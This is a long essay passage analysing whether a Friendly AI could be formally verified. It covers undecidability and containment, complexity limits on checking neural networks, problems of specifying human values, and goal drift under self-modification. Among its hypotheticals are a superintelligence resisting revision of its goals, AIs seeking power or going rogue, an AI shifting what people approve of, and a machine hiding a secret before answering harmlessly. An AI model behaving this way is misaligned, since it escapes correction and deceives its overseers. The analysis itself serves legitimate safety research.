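The central reply came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, whose *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) describes a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone who reads this program can see what it will do. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, but it leaves open whether some useful program can be proved harmless. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

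The reply also applies to large programs, and CSER cites the verification of an operating system. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, written in roughly 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. They could do this because they had designed the system with the proof in mind and did not have to verify an arbitrary program.

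One of Alfonseca and colleagues' illustrations now supports this reply. They compared containing a superintelligence to recognising "busy beavers", the machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can do this for every size. Among machines with five working states, the best candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, there were about 40 others that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and produced a computer-checked proof that 47,176,870 steps is the maximum. The collaboration solved this case by studying particular machines, although the general problem remains undecidable.

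CSER also questioned the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Engineers could design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program too, but people choose their calculations for a reason. CSER conceded that a particular program may still be too complex to predict in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

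If harm always shows itself within a finite time, undecidability does mean that some harmless programs can't be proved harmless, whichever true axioms one chooses. Suppose some set of true axioms could prove every harmless program harmless. Then one could decide whether any program is harmful by simulating it and watching for harm, while also searching through every possible proof for one that it is harmless. One of the two searches would always succeed, so harm would be decidable, which it is not. A Friendly AI might be among the programs without a proof, like the harmless bomb machine described earlier. But its builders have no reason to pick an arbitrary design, and they need only one that has a proof.

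### Building only what can be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, turned this reply into a design method. They accept that no program can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose that engineers start with a finite set of models and operations proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields an infinite collection of systems, each with a proof, that a program can list. They conclude that alignment should come from an AI's architecture, because checking a finished model may be impossible.

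Their simplest construction is a filter. A "judge" function takes the input and the model's proposed output and returns true or false. If it rejects the output, the system gives a dummy answer that the judge is known to accept. The system therefore always satisfies the judge, whatever model it contains, as long as the model and the judge always finish.

An ordinary neural network finishes because it performs a fixed number of operations. An AI agent that runs the network in a loop, acting on its own earlier outputs, may never stop, and a judge that examines single outputs does not judge the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps and about 32 possible final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

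The step limit offers little practical protection. At a billion steps per second, 2^80 steps take about 38 million years, and an agent could do a lot of harm in that time. The filter also depends on its judge, which may approve both halves of a harmful plan if it evaluates outputs separately. Melo and colleagues warn that halting does not make a system aligned, and that the same method can produce a provably misaligned AI. Their result refutes the claim that undecidability makes provable alignment impossible, but the value of the systems on their list depends on the judge function, which they take as given.

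Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, asked whether Rice's theorem applies to safety. The theorem covers traits that depend only on a machine's inputs and outputs, but Fox thinks safety depends on speed and memory use, which are not such traits. For example, an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren might have less than a second to avoid driving off a cliff. A machine that works out the right answer too late is not a moral driver, even if it gives the same answers as a faster machine. A machine might also write a secret into its memory, where someone watching could read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues could not establish undecidability from Rice's theorem, and that the question stays open until people define these traits more precisely.

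Fox is right about the scope of the theorem, but also proves that a trait outside it may still be undecidable. Adding a time limit often doesn't help. For example, a program could read an input of n characters, simulate some other program T for n steps, do harm if T has stopped by then, and otherwise print "all is well". This program finishes quickly on every input, but it is harmless on all inputs only if T never stops. So no algorithm can determine which programs are both fast and harmless if inputs can be arbitrarily long and the time limit grows with them. If the limit is a fixed number of steps, the program can read only a fixed amount of input, so a checker can in principle try every case.

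### Finite machines

Real computers have finite memory, so whether one ever reaches a harmful state is decidable in the strict sense. Anyone with unlimited time and a much larger computer could work it out. But an input of L bits creates 2^L cases, which are too many to check in practice when L is large.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that undecidability persists even in finite settings. The argument uses a theorem about first-order logic, a formal language for statements about the objects in a structure and the relations between them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list exactly those first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. His proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program, one can write a first-order statement that describes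 a complete run of it, laid out on a grid of time steps and memory cells. Some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when the program stops.

If each finite structure represents a possible configuration of hardware, no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. Gumbau Mezquita uses this result against Melo and colleagues, arguing that restricting an AI to finite, halting machines certifies one configuration, but an AI that rewrites itself may move to another. The need for a universal certificate therefore comes from self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that, for a system that does not change, certifying "any specific, fixed finite structure is decidable, by exhaustive search".

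Even a self-modifying AI does not obviously need a certificate for every finite machine. Any limit on size, such as the amount of matter on Earth, leaves finitely many configurations, which makes the question decidable again. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides, for every statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. Some statements of this kind are still easy to prove, such as that every non-empty finite queue has a first member, so CSER's reply applies here too.

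Gumbau Mezquita also claims that checking even a fixed machine can take impossibly long. For specifications in a sufficiently expressive logic, the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If P ≠ PSPACE, no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Gumbau Mezquita compares the task to chess, which has roughly 10^44 positions. Working backwards from the final positions would in principle find the best move in every position, but no computer could finish the calculation.

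Some questions about a huge system are easy because most of the system is irrelevant to them. For example, chess players have long known how a king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king, and they could prove it without solving chess. The theorem limits a framework that must handle every specification, but Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that it does not make every specification intractable.

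### Hard in the worst case

Complexity results about neural networks have the same limitation, although they concern systems closer to the ones people build. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes deciding whether some input makes a network misbehave as typically NP-complete for popular networks and safety properties. A single bad input is enough to prove that one exists, but if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide the question for every network. The paper also describes networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge in practice. A safety property of this kind might be that small changes to an image never change the label the network gives it, which is a much narrower requirement than Friendliness.

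Loops make verification harder, as Melo and colleagues warned. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) examines a network only four neurons wide that repeatedly takes its own output as input. Such a network can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Loosening the limit on the number of rounds raises the difficulty of verification from NP to NEXP, a class of much harder problems, and removing the limit makes verification undecidable. No general checker can therefore work for every network this small if the number of rounds is unlimited.

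In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) combines several such limits to argue that a verifier can be any two of sound, general and tractable, but not all three. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, general if it certifies every aligned system and covers all possible inputs, and tractable if it finishes in polynomial time. Exhaustive methods are sound and general but too slow. Methods that check a limited range of inputs are sound and fast but not general. Scoring a system by a learned measure of human approval is fast and general, but it may certify a misaligned system.

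Part of the argument is the familiar result that, in the worst case, verification is NP-hard for networks without loops and undecidable for systems that can imitate any computer. Another part is statistical and assumes that the verifier sees only the system's answers to finitely many inputs. In a simple example, Agarwal shows that a sound verifier with n queries can have a miss rate of at least 1/(2(n + 1)), or about 0.05 per cent for a thousand queries. This limits testing, whereas a proof is based on the program's text. In Agarwal's example, a single proof about a sorting program covers infinitely many lists.

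Agarwal originally proposed a third barrier. If two neurons in a network swap places along with their connections, the network's internal activity changes but its outputs do not, and Agarwal assumed that the two versions could differ in how aligned they are. But two networks that give the same output for every input would do the same good and harm, at least through their outputs, so it is hard to see why anyone would need to tell them apart. A later revision of the paper relies only on the other two barriers.

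The revision adds an experiment in which Agarwal trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast, sound checking method certified smaller squares covering up to 49 per cent of the region, but was inconclusive on larger ones. This illustrates the weakness of one quick method more than it illustrates the trilemma. The 32 neurons divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear within each piece, so an ordinary laptop could check the entire square exactly. Checking every piece becomes infeasible only for much larger networks.

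In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the bolder claim that perfect AI safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". Yao assumes that the AI is flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function on some large set of inputs, that it counts as safe only if no input leads to catastrophe, and that society's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more capable. Yao then argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, rather than NP-complete, because one harmful input is enough to prove that a system is unsafe.

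But a problem can be coNP-complete and still have many easy cases. The general problem of solving logical formulas is NP-complete, yet engineers who check chip designs routinely use programs that solve formulas with millions of variables. Some formulas with only a few hundred variables defeat the same programs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges that such results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. They make it unlikely that anyone will find a general procedure for certifying alignment under open-ended conditions. Builders need to know whether the systems they want are among the easy cases. Worst-case theorems don't settle this, but the difficulty of verifying even a few million neurons is a reason for doubt.

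Yao also claims that safe policies have measure zero among all policies, meaning that they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. Yao compares finding one to hitting an infinitely thin target. This would matter if builders chose policies at random, but having measure zero does not make safe policies hard to construct deliberately. Fractions also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet every number that a computer stores in the usual way is a fraction.

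The claim also fits poorly with Yao's definition, under which a policy is perfectly safe if none of its outputs causes any harm. If refusing to act is harmless, a machine that always refuses is perfectly safe. Slightly changing its settings need not stop it from refusing, so such machines can take up some volume. Yao's argument depends on a safety rule that cannot be applied correctly without context missing from the training data. If such a rule also sometimes forbids refusing, and the machine cannot tell when, there may be no perfectly safe policy, but that would follow from the missing information without any need for the geometry.

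### When "safe" means truthful

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once, but it defines these terms unusually. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is "trusted" if people assume that it is safe. It is an "AGI" if it has at least some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

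In its simplest form, the proof takes an AI called A that judges whether programs always stop, and builds a program G that runs A on G's own text. G loops forever if A answers that G always stops, and stops at once if A gives any other answer. A never makes a false claim, so it cannot answer that G always stops, and therefore G does stop. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that G stops. Humans can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI by this definition.

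The argument is valid, and Panigrahy and Sharan extend it. A similar program defeats a system that reports probabilities, even if those probabilities may be off by as much as 0.25. Another version replaces stopping with entering a "harmful" state. In that version, A can never certify a certain harmless program, although people who trust A can prove it harmless. Retraining A to handle this program doesn't solve the problem, because someone can build a similar program for the retrained system.

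But the definition of AGI is so strict that a careful human would fail it too. Suppose a computer could simulate an infallible logician named Alice, and someone wrote a program that loops forever if Alice says it stops, and stops otherwise. Alice could never truthfully say that the program stops, although colleagues who trusted her could prove that it does. Nobody would conclude that Alice reasons below the human level. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system with this limitation could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

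The definition of safety is even further from Friendliness. It requires only that a machine never say anything false, so a machine could meet it and still poison a reservoir. A Friendly machine could fail it by being wrong about a contrived program, without hurting anyone. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan's version for the computer science conference FORC 2026, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The new terms fit the theorem better and make it sound much less like a result about Friendly AI.

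### Powerful systems that nobody can prove powerful

Some limits apply to proofs of an AI's ability rather than its goodness. In 2006, Shane Legg proved one for programs that learn to predict the next digit of a sequence. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. For every number n, there is a program that learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n. But for any consistent set of axioms, once n is large enough, nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular program has this ability.

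The proof starts with a short program that runs any given predictor and always outputs the digit it did not predict. The predictor fails forever on the resulting sequence, which is only slightly more complex than the predictor. So a program that can predict every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of about n or more. The proof then uses a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, related to Gödel's, that any such set of axioms has a limit above which it cannot prove that any particular object is that complex. A proof that a program predicts every sequence up to a large enough n would also prove that the program's complexity is above this limit, so no such proof exists. So although very powerful predictors exist, nobody can find them by looking for a proof of their power.

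In the same year, Legg sketched an argument called *Unprovability of Friendly AI*. He later withdrew it, though Yampolskiy still listed it among the references of *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The theorem about predictors suggests an easy argument against provable Friendliness. If nobody can prove that a system is powerful, then nobody can prove that it is both powerful and Friendly. This is valid for Legg's very demanding kind of power, but by the same reasoning nobody can prove that a system is both powerful and written in C, so the argument doesn't identify an obstacle specific to Friendliness.

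Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies the same measure of complexity to safety. Hasan proves that for any fixed verifier that makes no false certifications, there is a level of complexity beyond which it fails to certify systems that do comply with the rules. Another verifier might certify them, as with the unprovable harmless programs above. Complexity alone also does not make a system hard to check. Adding a million random digits to CSER's one-line program, in a place where the program never reads them, would make it more complex but no harder to prove harmless.

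A safety proof can avoid Legg's obstacle by taking the system's power as given. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and they don't need a proof that it is good at chemistry to worry about what it might do with chemistry. The safety proof then only has to show that the system will not do certain things, however capable it is. Melo and colleagues' filter already works like this, since its guarantee holds for any model that halts. Rice's theorem still rules out a checker for all such systems, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one that engineers designed for the purpose. The engineers would need a property that is precise enough to prove and strong enough to protect people. Alfonseca and colleagues represented harm by a single command, HarmHumans(), and Melo and colleagues assumed a finished judge function, so neither group had to define such a property.

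## Whether Friendliness can be specified

Before anyone can prove that an AI is friendly, somebody has to state formally what it must or must not do. A proof that an AI will never call HarmHumans() is only as good as the definition of that command. Deep Blue's programmers could use the definition of checkmate in the rules of chess. There is no comparable definition of what is good for people, and several critics argue that nobody can write one in the form a proof needs.

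Keiper and Schulman's *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, 2011) argues that nobody can guarantee ethical robots without first knowing which ethical system is best and getting people to agree on it, which would mean solving all of ethics and probably the rest of philosophy too. The essay takes a definition from Yudkowsky, on which a friendly machine does what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of personal environment, and applies it to a robot babysitter. A child asks for ice cream, which causes none of those things. But the robot knows the risks of sugar and fat, and of too little fat, and the child may have skipped dinner or be terribly sad. If the child starts eating without permission, the robot must decide whether to use force. In another example, an armed robot can stop a gunman from shooting someone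 only by shooting the gunman, so it must either cause a death or let one happen. Better prediction would not help, because the robot would still need to know how to value the outcomes, and people disagree about that.

The ice cream example is weaker than it looks. Parents leave children with teenagers who have no complete theory of ethics, and most parents would accept either answer about the ice cream. A specification can allow both answers and still forbid giving the child bleach. The gunman example is harder to dismiss, because a short list of absolute prohibitions can forbid every available action. Engineers would then have to rank the prohibitions, and people disagree about the ranking.

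By then Yudkowsky had rejected lists himself. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes human values as a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. Each number is a sum, U1 + U2 + U3 and so on, with a term for each of hundreds of human drives. A programmer who writes ten commandments copies at most the first ten terms, and only roughly. The AI then ignores U11 to U245, and might, for example, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky added that human psychology doesn't really run on utility functions, so the choice of formalism already introduces some error.

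### Three people and a valley

Even a complete list of each person's values would leave the problem of combining them. Suppose an AI manages a valley for its three inhabitants, who rank three uses of the land as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | dam | farms | forest |
| Ben | farms | forest | dam |
| Cai | forest | dam | farms |

Ann and Cai prefer the dam to the farms, Ann and Ben prefer the farms to the forest, and Ben and Cai prefer the forest to the dam. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle.

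Suppose the designers want the AI's objective to be a utility function u that ranks one outcome above another whenever most people do. If most people prefer the dam to the farms, the farms to the forest, and the forest to the dam, then u must satisfy u(dam) > u(farms) > u(forest) > u(dam), which makes u(dam) greater than itself. No such function exists, because every utility function is *transitive* (if it ranks x above y and y above z, it ranks x above z) and these majority preferences are not.

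If the designers give the AI a utility function, it must go against at least one majority. It might rank the dam first, the farms second and the forest third, but then it builds a dam when Ben and Cai would both rather have the forest. An AI that follows every majority has no best outcome to aim for. It would replace the dam with forest, the forest with farms and the farms with a dam, each time with the approval of two people out of three. Holding a vote between two options and then a second vote between the winner and the third option would stop the cycle, but whoever set the order would choose the result. If the first vote is between the dam and the farms, the forest wins the second. If the first is between the farms and the forest, the dam wins, and if it is between the forest and the dam, the farms win.

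The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have similar trouble. With at least two people and three outcomes, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a transitive group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The group must prefer x to y if everyone does, its ranking of x and y must depend only on how individuals rank those two, and no one person may dictate the result. Reddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* describes a 2023 paper by Mishra that applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Mishra concludes that the method cannot scale up to align AI with everyone.

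Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If the AI could tell that Ann mildly prefers the dam while losing the forest would devastate Cai, it could weigh one against the other, provided it had a common scale for different people's feelings. Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, accepted that Arrow's conditions might not apply to an AI. He relied mainly on theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist.

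In that field, a single person's judgements can form a cycle, as in this version of a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. World A contains a million people with a welfare of 100 each. In world B, the same million have 101, and another billion people have a welfare of 1, so their lives are barely worth living. In world C, all 1.001 billion people have a welfare of 2. B seems better than A, since everyone in A gains and the extra people are glad to be alive. C seems better than B, since its welfare is higher in total and on average, and is equally shared. But many people are sure that A is better than C. Knowing how strongly everyone feels does not remove this cycle.

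Eckersley concluded that a system making high-stakes decisions about people should not have a utility function in the strict sense, and should treat some comparisons as uncertain. In the valley case, the AI must leave at least two of the three comparisons open. If it accepts that the dam beats the farms and the farms beat the forest, then by transitivity it must rank the dam above the forest, which contradicts the third majority. Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one majority, so the probabilities of contradicting each of the three majorities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. For a cycle of n comparisons, this lower bound is 1/n.

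Even with gaps in the specification, engineers could try to prove that the AI respects whatever comparisons remain. The proof would not cover the AI's choice between the dam, the farms and the forest.

### A target that moves

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a November 2026 paper by Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes the disagreement about values part of a wider argument. It claims that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can solve it in general where it is defined, and that solving it would not be enough to prevent serious harm.

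Großmann divides the problem of definition into three parts. The *normative* problem is to decide what the target should be, and the valley is a small case of it. Even agreement about how a person should act might not settle how an AI should act. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) points out that people do not always judge the two alike. The *epistemic* problem is to find out what people want and what an action will cause. For example, an AI might help a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless until a new pathogen turns out to use almost the same binding. The *dynamic* problem is that values change. Many views on gender and sexuality that were common a few decades ago are no longer acceptable.

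AI may cause some of those changes itself, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". If constant contact with AI makes people more comfortable with machines taking decisions, people will judge an AI that takes many decisions by standards it has helped to lower. An AI told to do what people approve of could succeed by changing what they approve of. Its designers could prevent this by fixing the target when they switch it on, but that would also preserve the moral mistakes of the time, just as a machine built this way in 1800 might still defend slavery.

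Defining misalignment by its results does not work either. Suppose that in 2000 an AI had invented the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its makers would have been delighted. If transformers later do terrible harm, someone who judges by outcomes must say the AI was misaligned all along. Großmann therefore wants people to fix the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what the defendant could have known at the time. A proof also requires a fixed target, since nobody can prove a statement whose meaning isn't settled.

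But an adequate specification may exist even if Großmann's first claim is true. Human values may fail to pick out a unique target because many targets are acceptable. Drivers disagree about the ideal speed limit, yet a town that chooses either 30 or 40 is better off than one with no limit. However, a town can change its limit next year, whereas a superintelligence with a slightly wrong specification might resist any change to it. How much the claim matters therefore depends on whether people will be able to revise the target.

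The second claim rests largely on worst-case theorems about verification, so it does not rule out verifying systems that engineers design to be checkable. Großmann grants that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

The third claim is that alignment does not "compose", meaning that many systems that each meet their specification can do harm together. An AI that helps its user write an objection to a planning application has done nothing wrong, but a million of them can overwhelm an office that depended on objections being tiresome to write. This is a good argument against specifications that cover only how a system treats its own user. It is less clearly an argument against Friendliness, because a machine whose actions are reliably good for people would have to take into account what all the other machines are doing. But it does make Friendliness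 harder to specify, since the specification must cover effects beyond a single conversation.

### Humans aligned with ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether people could give a superintelligence sensible instructions, leaving aside whether it would follow them. A superintelligence will probably have options that no human has imagined, so nobody can give an example. Conitzer therefore imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. The humans must do what the ants would want, according to the ants' own concepts, and they describe the results in a series of short memoirs.

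In the first memoir, humans serve ant colonies by building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease strikes, they don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks. They keep serving the surviving ants faithfully while colonies collapse. The humans have met their specification completely, but the ants have no concept of infection, so they could not have asked for medical research.

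Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. Humans who enjoy spearing anteaters breed them on enormous farms and drop them beside the colonies, then sometimes kill them too late to protect the ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. A ban on actions that the ants would not recognise might rule out the farms, but it also rules out an antifungal. In the memoir with this ban, the humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants but can only lead infected ants away from the nest. In another memoir, the humans may only give advice, which the ants can't understand. In a third, the Ant Hill is sacred and humans may change anything else. They use whole planets to defend the ants, who stay in the same hills on Earth and never learn that they might have lived elsewhere.

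Conitzer acknowledges that this applies only to an AI that is as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. If the AI understood every subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of studying just that subject, people could still usefully take part in its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He sees little reason to expect AI to be limited in this way, and notes that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what humans can comprehend.

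Another difference favours the humans, who can name a goal without understanding how anyone would reach it. A villager in 1348 knew nothing of bacteria but could have asked for an end to the plague and recognised success. Goals such as health and survival may therefore hold up much better than anything an ant could specify. They hold up less well when the concept doesn't clearly cover a new option. If an AI could run two identical copies of a person's mind, would deleting one be killing? The meaning of "kill" doesn't settle this, because nobody has ever needed it to.

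### Specifying a process

Yudkowsky's solution was to specify how the AI should find out what people want, and let it discover the values themselves. He called the target "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. Volition also excludes wishes that people would disown. If Fred plans to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the plan once calmer, the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

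The CEV of humankind is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, suppose our distant future selves would probably place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have.

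In the valley, better information might change someone's ranking and end the cycle, or the strength of people's wishes might settle it. Otherwise the AI should leave the question open for Ann, Ben and Cai. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". Yudkowsky thought of CEV mainly as a first step, a way to ask people what they want built. Their answer might be a different kind of AI or a constitution.

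Programmers who take this approach give up knowing what the machine will do. They couldn't check its conduct against a description of good conduct, because CEV is meant to find that description. They would have to prove that the program extrapolates correctly, and the definition of correct extrapolation refers to how we would wish to be extrapolated. Yudkowsky saw that this process needs a first definition precise enough for engineers. He did not have one, and he acknowledged that the problems he was still working on might be "impossible or ill-defined". The programmers would have to choose the first definition, and different reasonable choices might lead to different final answers. He also had not yet found a way to avoid an infinite regress, since the AI would be extrapolating a future that depends heavily on what the AI does. This is similar to the dynamic problem Großmann described 22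 years later.

People might also try to influence the result. Seth Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that anyone who can manipulate a society's values can bias an AI that follows them, and he counts CEV among the targets at risk. Extrapolation might undo the effect of lies, because people who knew more would stop believing them, but it would not help people whom the designers had excluded.

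The last of the ant memoirs describes something like CEV. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would want some ants to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood relativity would be a different creature. The Council could maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would be the Council's idea of what is good for ants. If the Council followed Yudkowsky's caution about distant extrapolations, it would do little harm, but also little that the ants could not already have asked for.

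### Principles from a fair procedure

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, also moves the question from values to a process, but his process involves people as they are. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, whether or not those principles are true. They might come from points on which moral traditions already agree, from asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or from voting. *The alignment problem's problem* (Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) replies that Gabriel was too quick to dismiss idealised preferences, a category that includes CEV.

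Gabriel and Keeling (2025) developed the idea in *A Matter of Principle?*. They argue that popular targets, such as following human intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when an AI's actions affect many parties, and offer those parties no justification. They propose that an AI should instead follow principles that result from a fair process.

Ann, Ben and Cai might well agree to draw lots even though they can't agree about the land, but the draw doesn't assure them of a good result. If the dam wins, Ben and Cai have been treated fairly, yet both would still rather have the forest. A fair process can also produce principles that later generations find appalling. Großmann considers the proposal more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining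 a fair process. The three orders of voting in the valley support this objection, since each produces a different winner and none is obviously less fair than the others. Still, defining a fair process may be easier than finding the right values, because people who have argued about justice for centuries do manage to agree on courts and elections.

Proof is also difficult because somebody has to interpret the principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles do not determine their own application to particular cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two datasets in which people picked the better of two AI responses. When principles conflict, whoever makes the choice also decides which principle matters more, usually without saying so. Judges have the same kind of discretion, and societies tolerate it because people can appeal against a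 judgement or change the law. But a mathematical proof needs a statement whose meaning is fixed before the proof begins, and "respect privacy" has no such fixed meaning, even if people chose it fairly.

### Settling for less

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a much weaker target in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). His first goal, "safety", is to avoid a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. His second, "benefits", is to get access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do. By his definition, people fail on the alignment problem if they fail on safety, and they solve it if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and can safely use those agents' main abilities.

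Carlsmith denies that this requires "complete alignment", by which he means that an AI fully shares the values we would hold at the end of ideal reflection. The usual argument for complete alignment is that nobody will be able to restrain or correct a superintelligence, so any error in its goals will eventually ruin the future. Carlsmith doesn't take either claim for granted. He thinks that limits on the AI's options and rules such as "don't lie" probably both have a role to play, and that people should not give up on being able to shut the AI down.

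Disagreement about values matters much less for a target like this. Suppose the valley had a fourth possible outcome, in which the AI poisons the water and kills everyone. Ann, Ben and Cai all rank it last, so it is not part of the cycle. A specification can forbid it without choosing between the dam, the farms and the forest, and Eckersley's argument gives no reason to leave open whether it is worse than those three.

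The wording is still difficult. Suppose a developer's written rules imply that an AI should lie about its own abilities in some situation that their authors never considered. Did they intend it to lie? Carlsmith admits that such cases are unclear, as is the line between persuading people and manipulating them. He thinks it will often be enough to prevent the flagrant cases, such as an AI that starts killing everyone, which the authors would have rejected after a moment's thought. That is a sensible standard for a developer or a court. A formal specification has to put every case on one side of the line, including the deleted copy of a mind. It could forbid all the doubtful cases along with the flagrant ones, though an AI that may do nothing resembling manipulation might be unable to give anyone advice. (Stating "nobody dies" as a claim about the physical world is a further problem.)

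Carlsmith makes clear that the weak target also leaves out a great deal. An AI general that obeys a dictator's order to invade a neighbouring country has not gone rogue, because somebody intended the invasion. The same goes for an AI that a doomsday cult builds to destroy the world. People might hand over power voluntarily and regret it. The benefits count as achieved once some group of humans could obtain them, even if that group is a totalitarian government with no interest in curing cancer. One developer's success also does not stop another developer's AI from taking over a year later.

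A system that meets only this target is therefore not Friendly. The obedient general passes Carlsmith's test, but its actions are not reliably good for people, including those in the country it invades. A Friendly AI could also fail the test, because refusing to hand an army back to a murderous dictator would count as going rogue. Carlsmith accepts that in some scenarios the future would go better if the AIs went rogue. So a proof that a system meets the weak target would not prove that it is Friendly, although it would be far more than anyone has now.

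Carlsmith wants the weak target mainly as an intermediate step. People who had safe superintelligent help could use it to work on the harder questions, including the ethical ones, before deciding how much to hand over. Conitzer expects less from the AIs that will come before superintelligence. They might help, but they would probably know as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence. Carlsmith's plan also requires that helpers asked to design the next generation of AI be motivated to keep their successors safe and correctable too, though they need not share all our values.

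## Whether good goals can survive self-modification

Suppose people manage to specify a good goal and build an AI that pursues it. The AI then rewrites part of its own program, the new version does the same, and so on. Any of these rewrites could damage the goal, and Yudkowsky wanted proofs mainly because of this danger.

Yudkowsky made this argument in reply to Kaj Sotala and a co-author, whose *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* had urged the Singularity Institute to work on imperfect safety measures for the messy AIs that other people would probably build first. He wrote that if every self-modification has an independent chance of warping the goals, then over a billion modifications these chances "will sum to ~1". In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing a draft paper, he concluded that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause a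 catastrophe. Tests on sample problems measure average performance and always leave some chance of a rare, disastrous fault, and each new version adds another such chance. Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way because, as Yudkowsky wrote in the 2005 message that MIRI quoted, a proof from consistent axioms has "no independent sources of failure", however many steps it takes.

### A billion small risks

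If each of n changes independently has probability p of corrupting the goals, the goals survive all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn).

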